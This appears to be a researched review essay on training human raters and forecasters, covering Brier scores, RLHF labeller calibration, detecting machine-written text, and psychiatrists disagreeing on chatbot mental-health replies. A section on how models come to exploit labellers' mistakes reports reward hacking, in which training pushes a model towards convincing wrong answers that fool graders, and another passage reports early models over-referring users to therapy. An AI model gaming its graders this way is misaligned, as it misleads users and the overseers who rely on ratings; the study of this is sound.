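Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) defines it as the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, where an outcome that occurred counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, her score is $(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$. If it doesn't happen, her score is 1.125. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

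Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 75% can expect a score of 0.375 if she says so ($0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 1.125$). If she says 100% instead, her expected score rises to 0.5, because she has a 25% chance of scoring 2.

The largest body of evidence comes from a series of tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of political and economic events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy in the first two years of one team, the Good Judgment Project. The training covered common biases and simple rules, such as averaging several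 estimates. It also taught people to use reference classes, which means looking at how often similar events have happened before. For example, someone forecasting whether a president will lose power this year might start with how often presidents in comparable countries lose power in a given year.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years. The training took less than an hour, and trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than a control group's. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes this as a rare exception to the general lack of evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions.

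The improvement is modest in absolute terms. Untrained forecasters who give a 61% chance to an event that happens would score 0.30. A 10% better score, 0.27, corresponds to giving it a 63% chance. That is still worth an hour of training if a developer collects many judgments, and the principles evidently helped with questions that the training had not covered.

How long the benefit lasts is less clear. Collins reports that the project provided training in each of the four years, so the results show that short training can keep helping when it is repeated, but are weaker evidence of how long a single session would help. Forecasters also learned the outcomes of their questions, so they could keep improving. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* found that, over three years, thousands of forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were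 much better calibrated than most of the experts in Cooke's studies, but the tasks were very different, and forecasters who learn the outcomes may find it easier to stay calibrated than labellers who don't.

Each year the project also put the most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, into elite teams of "superforecasters". If they had mainly been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that it did not, two years in a row. Their new teams may explain some of this, since teamwork also improved accuracy. The result is still encouraging for a developer who wants to select raters by their record, at least when the next questions are similar to the previous ones.

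### From near-term accuracy to long-term judgment

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included some questions that would be answered soon and others whose answers would come far too late to be useful. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity's survival forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as nearer events, and tried to persuade each other.

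By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

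As groups, then, the two were about equally accurate on near-term questions, despite their different long-term beliefs. Their scores therefore give no reason to believe one group over the other about the risk of a catastrophe this century. One group may still understand the long-term risks much better, and so make better long-term forecasts, without being more accurate on questions about the next three years.

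The institute also wanted to know whether people who forecast accurately in the short term made different forecasts about long-term risks. A relationship in either direction would be hard to interpret because many of the near-term questions have causes in common. If AI improved faster than most people had expected, those who had expected rapid progress would do well on several AI questions, and they might also be more worried about AI. Their good scores could then reflect one correct belief instead of a general ability to forecast. That belief would still be relevant to the long-term risk, but it would be much weaker evidence than several independent successes.

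Near-term skill could still be relevant to long-term judgment even if the data showed no relationship between them. With 38 questions, luck strongly affects individual scores, and this noise tends to hide a real relationship. Long-term forecasts also depend on many things near-term questions don't test, such as how governments would respond to a threat that doesn't exist yet.

Even waiting for the outcome would do little to show which of two small probabilities was more accurate. Suppose that one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.005. Raising a forecast from 60% to 61% for an event that then happens improves the score by about 0.016, more than three times the difference between those two scores. If the catastrophe is human extinction and it does happen, nobody will be alive to compare the forecasts.

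Researchers could learn more by asking near-term questions that people answer differently because they disagree about the long-term risk. For example, they could ask someone with a high estimate of the risk and someone with a low one which events in the next two years would change their minds, then have both forecast those events. The outcomes would test part of each person's reasoning about the long-term risk, which a good record on unrelated topics cannot do. But the two people might agree about everything in the next two years and still disagree about what comes after.

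## Contract labellers who rate language-model outputs

Labellers who choose between a chatbot's answers, unlike forecasters, usually don't find out how accurate they were. Developers prepare them much as examination boards prepare markers, by screening applicants, writing guidelines, giving feedback on practice items and replacing people whose labels look wrong. The answer key is usually the opinion of researchers or experts, so most of the evidence is about whether labellers agree more after training. A few researchers have used tasks with a hidden factual answer, which lets them measure accuracy as well.

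### From screening tests to calibration weeks

In one early RLHF project, labellers liked summaries that copied passages from the original text, and the trained model copied heavily. The labellers' judgments of quality seldom matched the researchers'. To avoid this, the team behind a later paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how well they were doing. On one subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the labellers seem to have applied the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did. But the team also used larger models and collected labels in larger batches, so we can't tell how much labeller training improved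 the summaries.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. They then trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on the contractors' example answers and rankings. Other labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. The model had therefore not just learned the original contractors' quirks, although the new labellers may have shared the same biases. InstructGPT also did better on a measure that doesn't depend on labellers' preferences, giving truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA benchmark. Nobody trained a comparison model on labels from unscreened people, so the value of the screening test is unknown.

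Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that developers now usually buy labels from specialised companies. The two sides first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The company then delivers labels weekly, typically for six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

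Improvement in a model trained on the labels is a useful test of them only if the developer can measure it independently. If other labellers with the same preferences decide whether the model has improved, the developer won't notice a mistake that both groups share.

Some developers now want labellers with specialist knowledge. Lambert says they have to book people for mathematics and coding weeks in advance. There is little public information on how companies train these people. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says no open model had been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it as of 2026. Independent research projects have published more about how they train labellers.

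### Four rounds of practice on robot videos

For *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 graduate-level annotators to rate AI-generated videos of robots and human hands at work. They gave each video two scores from 1 to 5, one for physical realism and one for how well it followed an instruction. In one video, a hand completed the requested task, but objects changed in impossible ways. The video scored 5 for following the instruction and 3 for realism.

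The annotators used a rubric that listed specific criteria for each score. For realism, they checked whether the hand or gripper kept its shape, whether the scene stayed stable and whether objects moved plausibly when touched. They also wrote down the evidence for their scores. They rated realism without seeing the instruction, so a video of the wrong action could still get full marks for realism.

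Before the real work, the annotators completed four rounds, each using 100 practice videos. Reviewers compared the annotators' answers with the rubric and gave feedback on disagreements. The table compares pairs of annotators.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average difference in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

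Most of the improvement came in the last round, so a developer who had stopped after three rounds would have concluded that the training did little. But Ma and colleagues report no control group and did not check the practice scores against an independent measure of accuracy. The annotators may have improved through feedback or just through practice, or the last videos may have been easier to score.

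Raters can also agree more by avoiding extreme scores. Suppose two raters ignore the videos and score at random, each giving a 3 with 60% probability, a 2 with 20% and a 4 with 20%. They would give the same score to about 44% of videos and be within one point on about 92%, close to the figures for the fourth round. This probably isn't what happened here, because the final benchmark scores are more spread out. Ma and colleagues calculate how far random guesses would be from those scores, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.6 for the two imaginary raters.

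Some indirect evidence suggests that the annotators' standard was sensible. Ma and colleagues trained a small AI judge on about 25,000 scores that the annotators had verified. Its correlation with the annotators' benchmark scores rose from 0.40 to 0.72, but it could have simply learned their shared habits. It also improved on VideoPhy2, another group's benchmark, where its correlation with the reference scores for physical realism rose from 0.18 to 0.35, so the annotators' scores were useful beyond their own project.

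It is unclear how much of this came from the four practice rounds, because nobody trained a judge on labels from people who had skipped them. Some of it may have come from the three AI models that proposed scores for the training videos, which the annotators then corrected.

### A qualifying quiz and damaged stories

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, studied how well language models give feedback on short stories. They made three damaged versions of each of 326 stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or machine-translating the story into German and back ten times. Several language models then commented on the stories, and 64 people judged a sample of the comments.

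These annotators first completed a tutorial with detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. After every batch of work, the researchers checked each person's speed and agreement with others, and graded the work of anyone who stood out. They replaced about 360 responses, or roughly 6%. Grading the work before removing it is a sensible precaution, because someone who often disagrees with the others may be careless or may be noticing things the others miss.

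The same labellers, after the same training, agreed much more on some questions than on others. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.95 for whether a comment called the story perfect, 0.61 for whether the comment was specific to the story, and 0.40 for whether the suggestions were correct. When the language model had called a story perfect, alpha was only 0.15 for whether the story was good enough. A quiz score averaged over all the questions could therefore hide poor agreement on the question the developer cares about most.

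The researchers had damaged some of the stories themselves, so they had a partial answer key. When a language model called a story perfect, the annotators agreed 58% of the time for originals, 42% for stories missing a sentence, 33% for stories with two sentences swapped and 30% for stories put through translation. They could tell damaged stories from originals to some extent, but they often accepted a story with a missing sentence. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, since a story can still work without one of its sentences and some originals had faults. Rashkin and colleagues say that annotators needed training for this task, but they give no results from before the training to show how much it helped.

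### Telling human writing from machine writing

Researchers can know whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but raters cannot look it up. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, used this to test three kinds of short training. They showed people passages of 100 words or slightly more from stories, news articles and recipes, some written by people and some by GPT-3. Each person judged five passages. There were 390 people in each training group and 390 in the untrained group.

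The first training group read about which features were useful, such as repetition and factual errors, and which were misleading, such as grammar and style. The second group judged three practice passages and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each. The third group saw each of those passages next to one from the other source, human or machine, and had to pick the machine-written one.

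| Training | Correct answers | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Practice with examples | 55% | 65% |
| Practice with pairs | 53% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Only practice with examples improved accuracy significantly overall, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Practice also made people much more confident, raising the share of "definitely" answers by 14 points while accuracy rose by 5. A developer who weighted these people's votes by confidence would therefore have given them too much weight.

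The practice did change what people looked at. In samples of their explanations, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%, and the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Clark and colleagues consider content a better guide, because GPT-3 already wrote fluently. People had apparently learned to pay attention to content, but three examples weren't enough to teach them what to look for in it. Agreement between raters stayed low, and groups that agreed more weren't more accurate. The group that agreed most, people who had read the instructions and judged stories, was right half the time.

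Long experience may help much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether articles of up to 1,000 words were written by a human or a machine, and to explain each decision in a paragraph. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did little better than guessing. They recognised 57% of the machine-written articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human-written ones. Five who often used language models for writing recognised 93% and mislabelled only about 3%, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

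The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the articles were longer, the language models were newer and the pay was better than in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. But the four inexperienced freelancers worked under the same conditions as the other five and were still close to chance, so longer articles, better pay and a request for reasons were evidently not enough to make them accurate.

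It is harder to show that experience caused the difference. Russell and colleagues started with five people, one of whom edited machine-written text every day and did almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, all of whom also did well. Leaving out the first strong performer, four of the remaining eight people did well. If background made no difference, the chance that those four would be exactly the four with that background is 1 in 70. Background therefore probably matters, but people who edit for a living may have been careful readers before they ever used a chatbot.

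If experience is the cause, it probably works like a long training course with known answers, because someone who asks a chatbot for drafts every day sees hundreds of texts and knows that a machine wrote them. The experienced group had learned which words and phrases chatbots overuse, while the others suspected any unusual word or neutral tone.

Most of what the five experienced people had learned also worked on unfamiliar models. When Russell and colleagues switched from an OpenAI model to Anthropic's Claude, the group's majority vote was still right on all 60 articles. However, one of the five, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, now mistook 30% of the human-written articles for machine-written ones. Another had recognised at least 87% of machine-written articles in the first three tests, but only 17% when they came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This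 person had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer, and recognised none of the articles when the researchers also told o1-pro to make its writing seem more human.

The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of 300 articles across all the tests, because they didn't all rely on the same clues. A developer who wants judgments to stay reliable when the model changes may therefore do better with several people who learned in different ways than with several who took the same course. These results are about identifying where a text came from, though, and someone who can recognize a chatbot's style can't necessarily tell whether its argument is sound.

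### How a model comes to exploit labellers' mistakes

Labellers who are right most of the time can still lead a model astray, because training changes the answers they have to judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a common way to limit this. If $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ the original model's probability of giving that answer and $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, then training maximises the average of

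$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A smaller $\beta$ lets it move further. With perfect optimisation, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 60% of the original model's answers are correct, 38% are obviously wrong and 2% are wrong but convincing. Labellers prefer a correct answer to an obviously wrong one 88% of the time, but prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these preference rates correspond to scores of 0 for obviously wrong answers, 2 for correct ones and 3 for convincing wrong ones. The last column gives the share of pairs in which labellers would pick the correct answer over a wrong one from the same model.

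| | Average score | Correct | Obviously wrong | Convincing but wrong | Labellers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 85% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.93 | 85% | 7% | 8% | 57% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 2.18 | 79% | 1% | 20% | 30% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 2.65 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 27% |

Light optimisation against labellers' ratings helps, because it mostly removes obvious mistakes. Heavier optimisation replaces correct answers with convincing wrong ones. The labellers are no worse at judging any type of answer than they were at the start, but the remaining wrong answers are the ones that fool them. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at the score would think the model was still improving.

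These labellers would score 85% on a qualifying test made from the original model's answers, but they would be right only 30% of the time with the model at $\beta = 0.5$. Lambert says that preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models, and the same presumably applies to practice items with known answers.

A small gain in labellers' accuracy can make the trained model much more accurate. Suppose that training teaches labellers to spot convincing mistakes, so that they prefer the correct answer to a convincing wrong one 73% of the time. Their accuracy on the original model's answers would rise only from 85% to 87%. But at $\beta = 0.25$, more than 99% of the trained model's answers would be correct, compared with 35% before the labellers were trained. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because a real model can make many kinds of mistakes and may learn to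 make one that the labellers' training didn't cover.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, observed the same pattern of improvement followed by decline. They trained one small language model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety research. An equally weak model graded the outputs, and a much stronger model, standing in for a human expert, checked the results. The scores from the stronger model rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even just before the decline, training against the weak grader had achieved only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. All the graders were AI models, so this doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit human graders.

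The early work with human labellers contains less evidence of such harm. InstructGPT became more truthful, as one would expect from the example when optimisation is light. In the summarisation study, labellers still preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time after controlling for length, which lowered the figure by about 5 percentage points. Some longer summaries may have been better, since they can cover more of the original.

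### A few experts who explain their judgments

A developer could also ask far fewer people and learn more from each. Ye and Benton tested this with written feedback. They trained the small model against the weak grader for a while, asked the expert for detailed comments and scores on some of the latest outputs, used these to improve the grader, and then resumed training. Because the comments concern the latest outputs, the expert can point out mistakes the model has just started making.

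In the table, 100% means that a method achieved the same improvement as training on the expert's own score for every output, which is much more expensive.

| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with improved rubrics | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader trained on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

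The rubrics helped with the stories, but with the research plans they did no better than the weak grader alone. Further rounds of feedback added little beyond the first rubric. Training the grader on the expert's full written comments, which contained more information than the scores, worked much better. When the researchers trained the grader only on the scores, the small model learned to exploit it sooner.

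Russell and colleagues also found that expert knowledge is hard to put into a guide. They turned the experienced readers' explanations into a guide to help AI models recognise machine-written articles. With the guide, the share of o1-pro's articles that one model recognised rose from 57% to 80%, but another model's share fell from 40% to 13%. Even with the guide, neither model could recognise the articles that o1-pro had written to seem human. A guide for new labellers might have similar limits, which would explain why the written instructions in Clark and colleagues' experiment helped so little.

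The savings could make human experts affordable, but the experts would still have a lot to do. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert judgments for the stories, so training on every score would have taken roughly 150,000. If a human expert needed 15 minutes to read and comment on a story, those 150,000 judgments would take 37,500 hours. The method that achieved 80% of the improvement would need about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. With so few people to prepare, a developer could give each of them weeks of practice instead of three examples.

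However, the expert was an AI model whose scores also defined success. If it overrated a certain kind of story, a grader that learned to do the same would count as improved. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs lose their variety, and the researchers had to stop the training by hand. An expert who reads one story at a time may give each a high score without noticing that they are all alike.

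Human experts could also disagree with each other, a problem Ye and Benton avoided by using a single model as the expert in each task. Two people can write equally careful comments and want opposite changes. Written reasons would at least help a developer find out whether one of them had overlooked something or they valued different things, which the developer could not learn from a pair of scores.

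## Clinicians who rate mental-health replies, and whether disagreement is error

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how far experts agree by asking three certified psychiatrists to rate the same chatbot replies. The psychiatrists trained together first but still disagreed about much of what they read. Better training might have brought them closer together, but it is debatable whether it should have.

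### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and obsessive behaviour. They varied how serious each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered every message, producing 360 replies.

The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. A rubric described what each score meant. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, rating practice replies and discussing where their scores differed. This session resembled the training of workplace raters, except that the psychiatrists discussed one another's scores instead of learning a consensus score.

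The table gives the intraclass correlation for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
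| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues follow a convention in which values below 0.40 are "poor", and no factor reached 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53, which is still only "fair" by the same convention.

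Agreement was lowest on boundaries, the rating for how clear a reply is about the model's limits and about when someone needs professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

Other developers may have similar disagreements in their data without readers knowing. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers and say that most give no agreement statistics in their methods sections. The early summarisation study did report how often labellers and researchers agreed.

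### The reasons the psychiatrists gave

The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist after the rating. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical steps, because someone who gets a cold reply may close the chat and never seek help. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know. Rater C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Rater A required only that it suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

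Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but coherent clinical philosophies. The interviews support this, but a gap in the rubric is a simpler explanation for part of the disagreement. A 4 for boundaries requires a clear statement of the model's role, while a 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Neither score fits a reply that has no disclaimer but recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep. Such replies were probably common, since Rater C was surprised by how few replies contained a reminder. The psychiatrists had to rely on their own views to score them, and one more line in the rubric might have removed much of the disagreement.

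Much of the disagreement on boundaries also arose because some raters were consistently harsher than others. A rough calculation from the published averages and score counts suggests that differences in harshness account for more than half of the variation in these scores. Correcting for these differences would raise the intraclass correlation from 0.09 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still low.

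Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries, and interpret it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative just because some raters are harsher than others. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although they never ranked two replies in opposite orders. A rater's overall harshness doesn't affect which of two replies they prefer, but if a developer blocked every reply that scored below 3, Rater C's standard would block nearly all the replies and Rater A's almost none.

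The researchers also misread Rater C's high scores on the two harm factors. In the rubric, a 5 on these factors means no harm, so this psychiatrist considered the replies safer than the other raters did, not more dangerous, as the researchers say. Rater C apparently found the replies safe but cold and lacking in disclaimers, which is also a coherent view.

Disagreement depended less on the topic than on the factor being rated. Each psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.60 points for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 points for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although it was marginally greater on hallucinations. They report a p-value of about 0.02 for the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD. Ten topics allow 45 such comparisons, so the gap is weak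 evidence that experts disagree most where the stakes are highest.

### What three raters can show

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that psychiatrists can train together, use the same rubric and still apply very different standards. The 360 replies are enough to establish this for the three psychiatrists studied, but a sample of three can't show how common each standard is in the profession. The three also differed in specialty and had between 4 and 13 years of experience, so Rater C's scores might reflect an emphasis on culture, a different kind of practice or a personal habit. A second psychiatrist with Rater C's outlook would have helped to separate these explanations.

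The study also can't show what the training achieved, because nobody rated replies before the session or without attending it. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so how consistently each would score the same reply is unknown. If their scoring was inconsistent, that explains some of the disagreement that would otherwise be put down to philosophy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement, but in discussing the study's limitations they accept that further calibration might resolve some of it, which fits their evidence better.

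### Applying the developer's standard

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make clear what they want labellers for. He distinguishes three possible roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Each role implies a different answer to whether disagreement is error.

Under extension, labellers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. If Rater A and Rater C disagree about a disclaimer, at least one of them has misjudged what the designers want, and training should correct that. The InstructGPT team took this approach, and Coyne quotes its statement that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences.

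The case for this view is strong. A chatbot has to respond to distressed people somehow, and a written standard lets outsiders see and challenge what the company chose. It also keeps the company clearly responsible for any harm. If labellers each follow their own philosophy, the model learns a mixture that nobody chose or defended. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, at least in matters of style.

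Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation and contrast it with descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own views to record how those views differ. To compare the two, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, each of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

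| Question and instructions | Same verdict | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this is hateful? | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Two of the groups answered the same question, so the detailed guidelines explain the large difference between them.

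People can evidently apply a shared standard to a question on which their own views differ. The psychiatrists' disagreement therefore doesn't rule out that some instructions could have made them agree despite their different philosophies. But scoring eight factors on five levels is much harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, and Röttger and colleagues measured only whether people agreed, not whether they applied the guidelines as intended.

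The main weakness of extension is that well-trained labellers will pass on a bad standard. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed this on optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, not on careless labellers. A company that taught its labellers to reward every referral to a professional could get a similar result, even with excellent agreement among them.

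### Supplying evidence

When labels are treated as evidence, developers ask labellers because the labellers may know something the developers don't. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two replies makes a suicidal person more likely to call a crisis line. This question has a factual answer, so psychiatrists who expect opposite results can't both be right. Their disagreement is a sign of error, but making them agree doesn't remove the error, and may do harm if they come to share a mistake. Jafari and colleagues similarly worry that longer calibration sessions could end up measuring conformity instead of independent professional judgment.

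Training would instead have to bring each psychiatrist's judgments closer to the facts, which requires learning what happened to people. Psychiatrists probably have a lot to learn. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

Rater B objected that "there's no blood test for a good response". This is true of the reply as a whole, but parts of it have consequences researchers could observe. The psychiatrists pointed out that outcomes take months or years to appear, and that the same reply can help one person and harm another. These problems make the answer hard to find, but they don't imply that none exists.

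Coyne includes a second kind of evidence, in which labellers help developers find out what a community thinks. If 40% of the community would find a reply patronising, then about 40% of a good sample of labellers should find it patronising too. Neither group is mistaken, and training them to agree would spoil the measurement. But Röttger and colleagues point out that developers who ask for personal views can't easily tell a labeller who sees the matter differently from one who misread the text.

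### Having the standing to decide

On the authority view, labellers' judgments settle a question because of who the labellers are. For example, frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't a professional may stop some people from relying on it too much, but may drive away others who have no one else to talk to. Even if researchers measured both effects exactly, people could still disagree about how to weigh them. The strongest argument for the authority view is that the people who will live with the result have a better claim to make this choice than a company or a panel of psychiatrists. If the company trained these people to give its preferred answer, it would be making the decision it had asked them to make.

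Coyne thinks labellers have the right to decide for the public only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developers agree to be bound by their decisions. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States clearly don't meet the first condition, so they have no such right. There may still be good reasons to preserve their disagreement, for example as evidence of the range of clinical opinion.

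A representative group would be expensive, because capturing the spread of a population's beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of people for each item, by Röttger and colleagues' estimate. A cheaper group may only look representative. Coyne warns that a company could remove labellers who disagree with it and still claim to follow its labellers' decisions, which would make the company seem less responsible for harm than it is.

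In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) make a related criticism. They describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, because developers collect people's judgments, as in a survey, then use them to determine what a model may say. But developers tell raters in advance what counts as good, and filter out or merge their disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF therefore falls short of survey standards, for instance in defining whose views it represents.

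Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible because labellers can't both defer to the designers and overrule them. He recommends splitting a labelling task into parts and choosing the labellers' role in each. In the psychiatrists' task, correctness would be a matter of evidence. The developer could decide how many disclaimers to require or leave that decision to a representative group.

Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating the factors differently, but based on how well raters agree. They would combine scores in the usual way where agreement is adequate and preserve the differences where it isn't. However, correctness and empathy had the same intraclass correlation of 0.20. A false claim about a medicine is an error however many psychiatrists believe it, while people can reasonably differ about how much warmth they want from a machine. A developer therefore can't tell from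 low agreement whether a question is about facts or values.

### Answers with no settled preference behind them

A developer who wants to preserve people's preferences has to assume they have some. Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labellers often answer without having a preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several issues were only weakly correlated over time, as if many had no stable opinion. Later researchers found that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

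In other cases, people form a preference while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. For example, they choose differently when told a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore distinguish between answers that reflect no preference, answers that reflect a preference formed on the spot, answers distorted by a faulty question or a misunderstanding, and answers that express a genuine preference.

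People sometimes gave nearly identical material different scores in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings of AI conversations and prompts. A search of PRISM found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. In PluriHarms, when people rated the harmfulness of two wordings of the same request, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

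Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which identical exchanges received substantially different scores. They attributed 25 to the absence of any preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgment of whether the content gave people any basis for a preference, so they are weaker evidence than the inconsistencies themselves. Someone who gives a greeting three different scores may also be inattentive, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

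Inconsistent raters can change the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, because someone who gives nearly everything 100 can't vary much between ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether removing inconsistent raters would lead to better reward models.

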